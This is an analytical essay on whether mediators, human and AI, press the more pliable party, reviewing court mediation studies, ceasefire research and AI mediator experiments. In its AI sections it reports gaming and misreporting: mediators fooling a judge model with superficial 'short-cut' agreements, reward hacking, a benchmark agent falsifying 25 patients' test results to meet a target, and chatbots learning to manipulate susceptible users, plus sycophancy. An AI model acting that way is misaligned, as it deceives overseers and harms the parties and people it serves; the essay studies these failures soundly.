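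Another explanation is that defendants owed a smaller share of the claim after mediation, averaging 55% in mediated settlements compared with 80% in judgments. Among defendants who paid something, those whose plaintiffs had conceded more were somewhat more likely to pay in full, even when the amount owed was the same. McEwen and Maiman thought a concession put pressure on the defendant to reciprocate. Neil Vidmar, who also studied small claims, argued that a defendant who admits owing part of a claim may regard a settlement for that part as a victory. Either way, a mediator who got her concessions from plaintiffs would have had a good compliance record.

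McEwen and Maiman found that defendants who thought the outcome fair were more likely to pay at least something, even after accounting for other factors. But among defendants who had agreed to a settlement, 75% of those who thought it unfair still paid in full, compared with 83% of those who thought it fair. Both figures are higher than the 63% who paid in full among defendants who thought a judge's order was fair. The 75% is a rough figure because only about 40 defendants thought their settlement unfair.

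McEwen and Maiman accepted that a weaker party may give in to a stronger one, but argued that the weaker party still bears some responsibility for the agreement because it could have said no. They suggested checking whether consent in a programme is meaningful by seeing whether people there reject tentative agreements. In Maine, about 35% of mediations ended without a deal. Their test is a sensible one for the programme, but it can't show whether the people who find it hardest to refuse were among those who refused.

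### Comparisons with going to court

Later studies mostly agree about compliance. Wissler (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases*, reviewed eight small claims studies that measured it, usually one to six months after mediation. Parties fully complied with between 62% and 90% of agreements. Most of the studies that also looked at trials found better compliance with mediated agreements, including the one that assigned cases essentially at random. But in that study, people whose cases went to mediation were no less likely to report new problems with the other side, and no more likely to feel that the dispute was really over.

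A Department of Justice Canada meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, combined five studies of whether people thought the other side had complied. The average effect size was 0.16 in favour of mediation. It was 0.14 in the three studies of voluntary mediation and 0.27 in the single study of court-ordered mediation, but neither of these was statistically significant. Only one study in the analysis measured long-term satisfaction. These results don't suggest that ordering people to mediate makes their agreements less durable, but one study of court-ordered mediation isn't enough to rule it out.

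An order to attend mediation is different from pressure to accept particular terms. A judge might order a contractor to spend an hour with a mediator who never asks for a concession, while a contractor who volunteers might face six hours of pressure.

The evidence on returning to court is less consistent. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* reports that only some studies outside small claims found less relitigation after mediation than after a judgment. One of the largest differences comes from minor criminal cases. Resolution Systems Institute's *Adult Criminal* summarises a 2021 study in which unmediated cases were almost five times as likely as mediated ones to return to criminal court within a year. However, the researchers did not assign the cases at random, and whoever chose cases for mediation may have picked the disputes least likely to resume.

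The longest follow-up, *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001), traced families twelve years after researchers had randomly assigned them to mediate or litigate over custody. Parents who lived apart from their children saw more of them if they had mediated, and this did not lead to more conflict with the other parent. That is an impressive result for mediation, but the abstract does not report how hard the mediators pushed.

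### What the mediator did and what happened later

Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, analysed recordings of 73 community mediations in Buffalo, New York, 63 of which produced an agreement. They interviewed the participants again four to eight months later. According to Resolution Systems Institute, 59% of complainants and 62% of respondents then said the other side had complied, and 76% of all participants said no new problems had arisen. Compliance may have been lower than in Maine because neighbours often promise to behave differently, which they can't finish doing on the day of the mediation.

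The researchers rated how well each agreement solved the immediate problems. These ratings did not predict compliance, better relations or the absence of new problems. Complainants judged that agreements had worked better when the respondent thought the mediation had been fair and had brought out all the problems.

This matters because the respondents seem to have been the more pliable side. *Process and Outcome Community Mediation*, a summary of research on similar cases, reports that complainants were more competitive and made more demands. Respondents criticised their own behaviour more, took more responsibility and made more remarks that hurt their own position. A mediator who takes advantage of this may get a quick agreement from someone who later stops cooperating. But respondents who knew they were in the wrong might both think the process fair and keep their promises, in which case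 the mediator's fairness would not be the reason they kept them.

Maryland's courts have looked more directly at mediators' techniques. For the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), Lorig Charkoudian and colleagues observed 116 civil cases, including small claims and landlord-tenant disputes. A few of the sessions were settlement conferences rather than mediations. Observers coded what the mediators and parties said. The researchers also surveyed participants before and after the session, telephoned them about four months later and checked court records after a year.

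| What the mediator did more of | On the day | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the parties for solutions | More agreements, and people felt less pressured | Fewer returns to court for enforcement |
| Met the parties separately | No clear effect on agreement, but people felt more pressured | More returns to court for enforcement |
| Offered opinions and solutions | No clear effect | People less satisfied, and less likely to say the outcome was working |

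The last row suggests that what people tell a mediator as they leave can mislead her. People did not seem to mind the mediator's opinions that day, but they were less happy with the outcome by the time of the follow-up phone call. Reaching an agreement made people more satisfied on the day but had no significant effect on any of the long-term outcomes.

These results fit the idea that pressure makes agreements less durable, but they have other possible explanations. *Process and Outcome Community Mediation* associates caucuses with high hostility and little joint problem-solving, so the cases with long caucuses may have been the most likely to go badly anyway. Charkoudian and colleagues tried to account for hostility by recording, for example, insults and whether anyone had called the police, but they could not have captured all of it. They also reached only 114 of the 269 participants for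 the long-term analysis.

The sessions were also unusual in that the parties spent an average of only 8% of the time in caucus, whereas in a commercial case they might spend most of the day there. In a Maryland study of custody disputes, which Resolution Systems Institute summarises, more caucusing was associated with a stronger feeling that the mediator had been respectful and neutral. Separated parents may be relieved not to sit across from each other, even though a private meeting can also be used to press one of them.

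A companion study compared people who had used mediation or a settlement conference with people whose cases came up on days when neither was available. According to Resolution Systems Institute's *General Civil*, those who had used either process were more likely to say three to six months later that the outcome was working. This comparison is fairer than one with people who turned mediation down. The result suggests that the Maryland programme did some good overall, even if some of its mediators' habits did not.

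### Ceasefires under outside pressure

In war, a settlement has plainly failed if the fighting starts again. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen, in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), studied how long ceasefires lasted in wars between states. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when they came about through outside pressure, and lasted longer when the battles had consistently favoured one side.

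Werner and Yuen explain both results by what the two sides could expect from more fighting. In an invented example, two countries are fighting over territory worth 100. The stronger expects to get 70 and the weaker 30, and continuing the war would bring each of them losses worth 10. Fighting on is therefore worth 60 to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker, so any division that gives the weaker side between 20 and 40 leaves both better off than war.

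A mediator now threatens the weaker side with sanctions that would reduce its payoff from fighting by 15 if it refuses to sign. The least it will accept falls from 20 to 5, and it accepts 10. While the threat lasts, it has no reason to break the agreement. Once the mediator loses interest, fighting is worth 20 again, twice what the agreement provides. The same can happen with the stronger side. If the mediator presses it to accept 50, it will have a reason to attack when she leaves, because it could get 60 by fighting.

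Not all pressure has this effect. If the mediator had pushed the weaker side only from 30 down to 22, that side would have lost 8 but would still have no reason to go back to war. An agreement can therefore last even though the mediator pressed one side into a worse deal. It becomes unstable when the terms fall outside what both sides would accept without her.

Outside pressure can also stop a war before the two sides have learned who is likely to win. When one side has won repeatedly, both have a similar idea of what more fighting would bring. If victories have alternated between them, each may think it could do better by fighting again, and there may be no division that satisfies both.

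Kyle Beardsley found a similar trade-off in *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), a study of international crises. Mediation helped the parties reach agreements and avoid further conflict in the short run, but crises were more likely to recur in the long run, especially when the mediator had used leverage. He argues that a mediator's promises and threats rarely last as long as they are needed, and that her involvement can keep the parties from working out terms they would accept without her.

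If this is right, pressed agreements should last when the mediator stays involved. The agreement between Israel and Egypt over the Sinai fits this pattern. The United States withheld arms from Israel in 1975 to get it, and Israel and Egypt signed a peace treaty in 1979 that has held for decades. Washington has given both countries large amounts of military aid since then, so the treaty hasn't been tested without that aid. Both may also have had their own good reasons to stop fighting. The failed Darfur agreement is a poor test because most of the rebel leaders never signed it.

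Lindsay Reid (2017), in *Finding a Peace that Lasts*, distinguished two kinds of leverage in civil wars. Capability leverage comes from money and military power, while credibility leverage comes from a mediator's knowledge of the conflict and historical and cultural ties to the parties. Reid found that capability leverage helped in the short term, while credibility leverage was associated with lasting peace. A neighbouring country that knows each side's limits may be better at finding terms both will accept. It will also still be there in ten years, when a distant power may have turned to another crisis.

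The selection problem is at least as serious here as in small claims. Powerful governments tend to intervene in wars that nobody else has managed to stop, and those wars might have restarted anyway. Researchers can account for things like the number of deaths, but not easily for how much the two sides distrust each other. Parties that accept a mediator with local ties may also be the ones that already want peace.

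### Courts, armies and pressure on one side

The research on Maryland courts and the studies of war both found that more forceful methods went with worse results later. Both also suggest that whether the parties sign an agreement is a poor guide to whether it will last.

But a civil settlement reached under pressure should usually be harder to escape than a ceasefire reached the same way, because a court can enforce it. Suppose the mediator is also the contractor's lender and threatens to call in the loan, which lowers the contractor's limit from $21,000 to $18,000. The contractor and the homeowner settle at $19,000. Once the threat has passed, the contractor would rather have refused, just as the weaker country would. A country in that position can go back to war, but the contractor has signed away the claim, the homeowner has paid, and a court would probably hold the contractor to the deal.

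Durability is a weak warning sign of pressure when a settlement requires only a single payment. It is more useful when people have to keep cooperating, as neighbours and separated parents do, because they can break the deal in many small ways that no judge will bother with.

None of these studies shows what happens when a mediator presses only one side. In Maryland, observers coded how often the mediator openly supported or criticised one person's position, but this made up less than 1% of what mediators did on average. Respondents to the survey reported whether the mediator had "pressured us", so a contractor who had faced all the pressure would have had to decide how to answer for both parties. Werner and Yuen compared ceasefires reached with and without outside pressure, so their comparison doesn't show whether the ceasefires that failed were those in which the weaker side had taken most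 of the pressure.

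## Agreement rewards: how AI negotiators and mediators are trained and scored

Researchers can choose an AI mediator's incentives and read every message it sends to each side. They can rarely change what a practicing human mediator gains from a settlement, and confidentiality usually keeps them out of the mediator's private meetings with each side. Several teams have built AI mediators, and the scores they use show what they count as good mediation.

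### Training by reward

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word, using probabilities it learned by predicting text that people wrote. Developers can then adjust those probabilities through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm makes the choices that preceded high scores more likely.

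Suppose a mediating model opens half of its practice cases by asking both sides what matters most to them, and the other half by proposing the midpoint. If 60% of the first group settle and 40% of the second, a reward of one point per settlement will gradually make the model open with the question more often. The algorithm reinforces whatever raises the recorded settlement rate, regardless of why it works. It would also reinforce lying if lying got 60% of cases settled, or a phrase that caused the scorer to record a settlement that had not happened.

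With a reward like this, a deal between the contractor and the homeowner would earn one point even at $19,000, which is $2,000 below the contractor's limit. A deal that leaves a party worse off than no deal is a false agreement. People normally refuse such deals, but someone who is confused, tired or misled may accept one, and so may a language model playing a party in a simulation.

A negotiator that works for one side can have a different reward. If the contractor's software earned a point for every dollar above $21,000, it would score zero for failing to agree and lose 2,000 points for a deal at $19,000. It would then have a reason to walk away from a false agreement, and also to take as much of the homeowner's money as possible.

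Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained an early negotiator of this kind at Facebook in *Deal or No Deal?*. Two players had to divide some books, hats and balls, whose point values differed between the players. The model first imitated human conversations and then practised against another copy, with its own points as the reward. It learned to hold out for longer. It also sometimes pretended to want an item it had no use for, so that it could concede it later. Both players scored zero if they failed to agree, and an agreement could never score less than zero, so a false agreement was impossible in this game.

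In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had two models bargain over a price while a third advised one of them on how to do better. The stronger models got better prices over repeated rounds but were also more likely to lose the deal. Rewarding a negotiator for its own gain can therefore lead to fewer agreements. A mediator has no gain of its own to maximise, so its developers have to decide what else to score.

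### How ProMediAgent learned to mediate

In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a mediator called ProMediAgent on Chinese civil disputes, such as quarrels between neighbours and claims for unpaid wages. They took 972 cases from published books on mediation and used language models to rewrite them as conversations that kept to the recorded facts. Each of the mediator's turns is labelled with one of 11 strategies, most of which come from Chinese manuals for mediators. The strategies include combining legal and moral arguments, bringing in a friend or relative, and praising a party for being reasonable. In "strategic ambiguity", the mediator blurs minor issues, for example by telling a couple not to dwell on who was right.

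ProMediAgent has two parts. A small model, the planner, picks a strategy, and a larger one writes a message that follows it. The training concentrated on the planner and had these steps:

1. The planner learned to imitate the choices of strategy in the rewritten cases.
2. It then practised on simulated disputes, in which language models played the parties.
3. As each dispute went on, a judge model answered a multiple-choice question about whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or been explicitly resolved.
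4. The researchers took several answers from the judge, turned them into numbers and averaged them.
5. An algorithm made each strategy more or less likely according to the scores that followed it.

The total that the algorithm used for a choice made at turn t was

G = r(t) + 0.999 r(t+1) + 0.999² r(t+2) + …,

where r is the judge's score at each turn. Multiplying by 0.999 makes later scores count slightly less. Conversations could last at most 20 turns, so a score at the very end still counted for about 98% of the same score at the start. The formula itself therefore put little pressure on the planner to hurry.

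This reward is less strict than one point per settlement, because the judge could also credit progress. But none of the judge's four answers concerned whether the terms were fair or who had made concessions.

| Version of ProMediAgent | Cases resolved | Average turns | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage of training | 69% | 12.6 | 0.803 |
| After imitation | 77% | 11.6 | 0.967 |
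| After reinforcement learning | 91% | 10.3 | 0.989 |

The last column shows the average number of levels that the parties moved up during a case, on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, a party denies any responsibility. At the second it admits part of the problem, at the third it bargains over details, and at the fourth it accepts the resolution.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of resolved cases by 14 percentage points but raised the average improvement in the parties' attitudes by only 0.02 levels. If the parties in each additional resolved case had climbed just one more level, the average would have risen by about 0.14. Wei and colleagues attribute ProMediAgent's weaker result on attitudes to the reward, which included no explicit signal about them. A general-purpose model without this training, using Fu and colleagues' feedback technique, improved attitudes more (1.086)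 but resolved only 77% of its cases.

The 91% resolution rate is also less impressive than it looks. The planner was trained on scores from the same kind of judge that later decided whether cases were resolved, so it could have reached 91% by learning to score well with the judge rather than to settle disputes. Eight experienced human mediators also assessed whether cases had been resolved, but those cases came from a different model without this training. The test set was also small, at roughly a tenth of the 972 cases.

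### Short-cut resolution

Wei and colleagues noticed that AI mediators sometimes reached a superficial agreement without dealing with everyone's claims. They call this "Short-cut Resolution" and say the models exploit the judge to end the conversation early.

In one example, two large cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog and then bit and scratched her when she kicked them. Their owner, Mr Li, said he would take only partial responsibility. Mrs Qiu said she would compromise but needed her costs covered fairly. The mediator then announced that they had both agreed to compromise and work it out together, without naming an amount or a share of the bill. The judge still gave the conversation full marks.

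The mediator in that conversation was a prompted ChatGPT, not ProMediAgent. The example therefore shows that a mediator could fool the judge, but not that training against the judge had taught one to do so. Wei and colleagues do not report how often short cuts occurred before and after training, which would be the most useful comparison.

In the paper's contrasting example, ProMediAgent handled the same dispute more thoroughly, taking 14 turns instead of 12. Both parties accepted that Mr Li would pay part of the medical costs, and both rose from the bottom of the attitude scale to the top. But Mrs Qiu had started by asking him to pay all of the costs, and her concession counted as the greatest possible improvement on the scale even if she was entitled to the full amount.

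The attitude scale can show when a mediator has declared a deal before the parties have accepted one, but it can't distinguish persuasion from giving in. Adding the scale to the reward might reduce such shortcuts, but it would also reward the mediator for getting a claimant with a good case to stop pressing it.

A false agreement would be even harder to detect. Each simulated party's profile contained an identity, a situation and a list of claims but no reservation point, so nobody could check whether a deal was worse for that party than no deal.

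### When simulated parties give in

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues varied how the parties behaved rather than training a mediator to get agreements. Their system, AgentMediation, simulated 330 real Chinese disputes with language models in every role. The researchers could tell a party to be competitive, collaborative or accommodating (putting the other side's interests first). A case counted as a success only if every party accepted the final proposal. Each party also rated its satisfaction, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

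The main experiment used the model DeepSeek-V3, and a repeat used another, GLM-4-Plus. The table covers the runs in which every party had the same style.

| Parties' style | Success, DeepSeek | Satisfaction, DeepSeek | Success, GLM | Satisfaction, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 | 71% | 66.9 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75% | 68.0 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 82% | 71.2 |
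| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 18% | 53.1 |

With DeepSeek, accommodating parties settled far more often than parties with no assigned style but were slightly less satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this "Surface-level Consensus", meaning that people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. But the drop was only 1.4 points, and with GLM satisfaction rose slightly.

Comparing accommodating parties with collaborating ones gives a more consistent result. With DeepSeek, the two groups had almost identical success rates, but the collaborating parties were nearly eight points more satisfied. With GLM, they were also more satisfied, though by a smaller margin. An agreement reward would be the same whether two people had found good terms or suppressed their objections.

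These satisfaction scores are weak evidence about people, because a language model produced them while playing the party. When Chen and colleagues compared a model's ratings with those of legal experts, agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The experts agreed with each other no better (0.34), so satisfaction may simply be hard to judge from a transcript.

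Chen and colleagues also ran cases in which only one party had an assigned style. When that party was accommodating, 88% of cases settled, compared with 29% when it was competitive. The cases with one accommodating party are the closest these simulations come to the contractor's position, but the researchers averaged satisfaction across everyone in the case. The average was about the same as when no party had an assigned style (54.2 against 54.8). It would not have changed if the accommodating party had been ten points less satisfied and the other side ten points more.

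### An AI mediator with human sellers

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes an experiment in which people recruited from an online platform played the seller in a dispute and GPT-4o played the buyer. The buyer claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two had to settle a refund, the bad reviews they had posted about each other, and any apologies. The researchers assigned the sellers to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator.

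The AI mediator was a pair of models. After every message, a fast model rated from one to ten whether to intervene, and if the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote a message. The human mediators were novices from the same platform. Human and AI mediators had the same written guidance and could see how much each side valued each issue, which real mediators usually have to work out for themselves.

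| Mediator | Disputes | Ended with someone walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human | 50 | 58% |

Chance could easily have produced the differences (p = 0.53), so the experiment gives no good evidence that either kind of mediator affected the number of agreements.

The novice human mediators earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties agreed and nothing extra if either side walked away. The bonus rose with how much of the possible joint benefit the deal achieved, so they also had a reason to look for good terms. The AI had no bonus and was instructed to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. If the bonus led the novices to push harder, they still did not get more deals than the AI. But they differed from the AI in too many other ways for this to be a test of the bonus.

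The AI suggested a trade-off, such as an apology in return for removing a review, at 38% of its opportunities to intervene, while the novices did so at 7% of theirs. The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI intervened, but not after a human mediator did. When the two sides cared about different issues, which leaves room for trades, sellers did better with the AI than with a human mediator (p = 0.04). The effect on the two sides' combined points just missed significance (p = 0.056), and the effect on the buyer's points alone was not significant.

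These results fit a mediator that looks for good trades better than one that wears one party down. But another language model coded the messages for trade-offs, and the novices may not have known how to use the list of priorities. Hale and Gratch think the comparison with novices is worthwhile, but say that using AI mediators in high-stakes professional settings would require testing them against trained mediators.

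The scoring also ruled out false agreements, because conceding on every issue earned zero points, the same as walking away, and a seller could therefore never lose points by agreeing. Still, more than half of the 164 disputes ended in a walkaway. In one published excerpt, a human mediator asked the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the seller agreed at once. The buyer then refused to apologise without an admission of fault, the seller wrote an angry message, and the buyer walked away. GPT-4o played the buyer and could also end the dispute, so the walkaway rates partly reflect how it plays an angry customer.

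### An AI that agreed too much

Developers also train general-purpose chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a mediator, flattering the person it is talking to is the opposite fault from pressing them.

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested an AI that prepares people for mediation. Students imagined that they were about to negotiate with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes talking to the AI, which was built on GPT-4o, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Afterward, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident that everyone could get a good outcome.

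But 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators'. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the three issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. If every roommate had used the AI, they might all have arrived less willing to compromise.

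Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how likely the student's hopes were to come true. They also gave stricter rules to a second model, which checked each message before the student saw it. That model rejected 2.6% of messages in the first study and intervened in 22.2% in the second. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Trust in the mediator rose less than before, and the increase was no longer statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show that the new prompt caused the smaller rise.

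Changing the instructions removed most of the flattery without retraining the model. But human mediators press people partly by asking how realistic their hopes are. The AI met only one party and no negotiation followed, so the study can't show whether it would have questioned everyone equally or whether its questions would have led to concessions.

Another part of the system estimated each student's priorities and emotions, and how cooperative or competitive they were. Its typical error in inferring preferences was 36% smaller than the human mediators', which is useful for finding trades. The study did not measure the separate skill of judging how far someone will move under pressure.

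### Scoring the conversation as well as the deal

Researchers who want to avoid rewarding agreement alone have tried scoring the negotiation process. In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated multi-party negotiations using training exercises from Harvard Law School. A judge model estimated, turn by turn, how closely each pair of parties agreed on each topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates into a consensus score. They also scored how quickly the mediator reacted when consensus fell, whether consensus then improved, and how skilful the intervention was.

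When the parties were competitive, consensus rose by 10.7 points with a mediator designed to diagnose misunderstandings and emotional problems, 7.0 with a simpler AI mediator, and 6.8 with no mediator. When the parties preferred to avoid difficult topics, consensus rose less with either mediator (13.3 and 14.3 points) than with none (17.5). Each figure is an average over 30 conversations, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

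The skill of an intervention had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether consensus improved over the next few turns. Consensus often fell after a good intervention. Liu and colleagues think this happened partly because competitive parties rejected even good suggestions, and partly because a good mediator brings hidden disagreements into the open, which they call "Constructive Friction". A mediator trained to raise consensus within five turns would learn to leave those disagreements alone, so it might never bring up who will fix the tiles with the contractor and the homeowner.

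A consensus score also doesn't measure which party moved. It would rise by the same amount whether the contractor accepted the homeowner's $20,000 or the homeowner accepted the contractor's $30,000.

GUIDE, a system from a Google DeepMind project with the same lead author, has a broader set of scores. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and had it improve a written list of rules for facilitating groups. The model drew lessons from 432 conversations between real people, including their feedback afterwards. A judge model then compared what the AI would say under the new and old rules at the same point in a conversation, and the judge's choices determined which rules were kept. The researchers had first adjusted the judge until it agreed reasonably well with human raters.

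They then tried the rules on 154 new groups of three people, each of which discussed, negotiated and tried to reach consensus. Participants felt safer and better heard, and reported less friction, than those in earlier groups whose AI facilitator had followed prompts written by experts. The new facilitator also spoke about 25% less often. The researchers compared groups from two separate studies without random assignment, so differences between the participants may explain some of the improvement.

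GUIDE's negotiation exercise comes closer than the other experiments to testing how an AI treats a weaker party. Groups of three had to form a team and divide real money under rules that gave members unequal bargaining power and ruled out an even split. Success meant agreeing on a valid division, whoever got the larger share. Ratings of the experience varied less within groups than before, which may mean that fewer people felt left out, though someone can feel well heard and still accept a small share.

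### Which side the AI asked to concede

These experiments provide little direct evidence on whether AI mediators press one side harder, because the researchers mostly scored cases or groups as a whole.

| Study | Who the parties were | What the scores reveal about each side |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Language models | Attitude change, averaged across parties |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models | Satisfaction, averaged across parties |
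| Hale and Gratch | A person and a language model | Points for the buyer and the seller |
| Bergen and Kraus | One person, with no joint session | No second side to compare |
| Liu and colleagues, on ProMediate | Language models | Agreement, averaged across pairs of parties |
| Liu and colleagues, on GUIDE | Three people | How much ratings varied within a group |

None of these scores records which side the mediator asked to concede. Hale and Gratch came closest, because they reported each side's points and coded what the mediators' messages did. One of their codes covers suggestions that a party change its offer, but it does not distinguish the buyer's offer from the seller's.

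Researchers could add that distinction without running another experiment. They could go back through the transcripts of the jersey disputes, mark whether each request was directed at the buyer, the seller or both, and compare the totals with how readily each side had conceded beforehand. The results would still be hard to interpret, because the seller was always a person and the buyer was always GPT-4o with the same priorities. A mediator that asked more of the seller might be responding to the seller's flexibility, the seller's role in the dispute or the way GPT-4o wrote.

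## Whether the pressures on human mediators carry over to AI

Nobody has counted which side AI mediators ask to concede, so the case for expecting them to press the party more willing to move is an inference from how developers reward them. The example of the contractor and the homeowner, with invented probabilities, can illustrate this inference.

### What an agreement reward would teach

Without pressure from the mediator, the contractor and the homeowner each accept a proposal half the time, independently of each other, so they settle in 25% of cases. If the mediator pushes one of them before they answer, the contractor's chance of accepting rises to 80%, but the homeowner's rises only to 55%. Pushing the contractor therefore leads to agreement in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases, and pushing the homeowner in 0.5 × 0.55 = 27.5%. A system that earns one point per agreement will try both in training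 and end up pushing the contractor.

The system can learn this without any idea of weakness or fairness, but it does need some clue about who will give way. Pressing one party at random would settle about 34% of cases, so the system would earn more reward by also learning to recognise the contractor. A human mediator might press the contractor to save effort, but this example has no penalty for effort, and the reward for agreement is enough to teach the system to do the same.

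An AI may also have time to push both parties. Then 44% of cases would settle, only four percentage points more than if it pushed the contractor alone. Pushing both would be the best policy unless it risked driving the homeowner away. If pushing the homeowner made them walk out one time in ten, the settlement rate would drop to 39.6%, and the system would do better to push only the contractor. Rewarding an AI for agreements could therefore lead it to learn both suspected behaviors, pressing the contractor and taking care not to upset the homeowner.

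### Rewarding something other than agreement

A developer could instead reward the system according to the smaller of the two parties' gains over their reservation points, which are $21,000 for the contractor and $27,000 for the homeowner. If pushing the contractor leads to a price of $22,000, the smaller gain is the contractor's $1,000. If pushing the homeowner leads to $24,000, both gain $3,000. Multiplied by the chance of agreement, these gains are worth $400 and $825, so the system would learn to push the homeowner.

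| Reward | Average score, pushing the contractor | Average score, pushing the homeowner | Better push |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per agreement | 0.40 | 0.275 | Contractor |
| The two gains added | $2,400 | $1,650 | Contractor |
| The smaller gain | $400 | $825 | Homeowner |
| The two gains multiplied, in thousands of dollars | 2.0 | 2.475 | Homeowner |

When only the price is at stake, the two sides' gains from any agreement total $6,000, so rewarding an AI mediator for the sum of the gains has the same effect as rewarding it for each agreement. Rewarding it for the product of the gains instead favors the Nash solution to a bargaining problem. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) lists that solution with two others, one that gives both sides equal gains and one that gives each side the same share of the most it could have gained. If a dollar matters equally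 to both sides, all three set the price at $24,000 here.

The reversal depends on how far each push moves the price. If pushing the homeowner raised the price to only $22,400, the average score would be $385, and the system would go back to pushing the contractor.

A bigger difficulty is that the parties hide their limits. As *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out, they may not even know whether a deal is possible. A developer can avoid this problem in training, because whoever writes the simulated cases sets the limits and can calculate the reward without showing them to the mediator. With real people, the developer would have to ask for their limits. A contractor who claimed a limit of $23,000 would move the even split from $24,000 to $25,000. If the homeowner responded by claiming a limit of $22,500, a deal would seem impossible.

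Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' limits are private and taking part is voluntary, no set of rules can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) explores a mediator that learns only which direction each side would like the terms to move. That could help in a dispute over several issues, but it would tell the mediator nothing new about the price dispute, since everyone already knows that the contractor wants a higher price and the homeowner a lower one.

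Even true limits may be a poor basis for judging fairness. If more debt lowered the contractor's limit to $19,000, the price that gives both sides equal gains would fall to $23,000. In Ruth's case, the reward would count $26,000 as a gain because her fear of Karl had lowered her limit to $25,000.

Another option is to score what the mediator does rather than the outcome. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), a test of mediation between people from different cultures, a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how well a message carries out a specified mediation move. A system trained on such ratings would not be rewarded for reaching a settlement. But it might still carry out every move well while directing most of the demanding ones at the contractor.

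### Human and AI mediators compared

| | Human mediator | AI mediator | Likely effect on an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Fees and future referrals | None, but its operator may have a target | Depends on what the operator rewards |
| Effort | Gets tired and wants to finish | Can talk for as long as the parties stay | Less reason to choose the easier side, but it can outlast a tired contractor |
| Angry clients | May fear losing them | No fear, but training may have rewarded pleasing people | Unclear |
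| Records | Caucuses usually leave none | The operator can log every message | One-sided pressing is easier to find |
| Reach | One case at a time | The same model in thousands of cases | A small bias adds up |

The argument about human mediators assumes that somebody rewards them for agreements. An AI mediator's developer and operator decide whether to reward it for them. If they do, the danger is reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as raising a measured score by exploiting what the measure leaves out. This includes neglecting unmeasured qualities, so it would cover a mediator that got agreements without regard to their terms. The survey cites a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. It treats this comparison of two models as only suggestive.

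An operator can also give an AI a target in its instructions, without training it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks in which breaking a rule would help them reach a target. In one task, an AI had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. One model rewrote the test results of 25 ineligible patients. The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was 25% or higher for most models.

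However, a goal doesn't always lead to misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents ran simulated coffee roasters and tried to maximise profit. None of them traded with its rival or even sent it a message.

Human mediators may keep pressing because they believe it produces agreements, though whether it does is uncertain. If pressing didn't work for an AI mediator, training would gradually discourage it. But the AI would be learning from simulated parties, and if they give in more easily than people do, it might learn a habit that fails with real disputants.

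*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) is the closest precedent for the premise that pressure gets the most from the pliable party. It trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate the users on whom manipulation worked. This suggests that a reward can teach a model whom to push as well as how. But each chatbot dealt with one user at a time and was rewarded for the user's approval rather than for reaching a settlement.

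Professional codes do little to stop a human mediator from mildly pressing one side. A developer could do better by checking an AI mediator's logs, but reading messages one by one is not enough. Bergen and Kraus concluded that their checking model had approved messages that were each harmless but together amounted to too much flattery. One question about the contractor's cash needs may be equally harmless, so an auditor has to compare the total pressure on each side. The stakes are also higher than with one human mediator. A system that shifted the price by $500 against the calmer party in 20,000 cases would cost those parties $10 million in total, although its developer could also correct all future cases at once.

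The last premise, about harm, changes least. A contractor who settles for $22,000 has the same money whoever mediated.

### Whom a sycophantic mediator would please

Sycophancy is the closest AI equivalent to a human mediator's fear of an angry client. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes it as a form of reward hacking. In a caucus, a sycophantic mediator would probably side with whichever party it was meeting.

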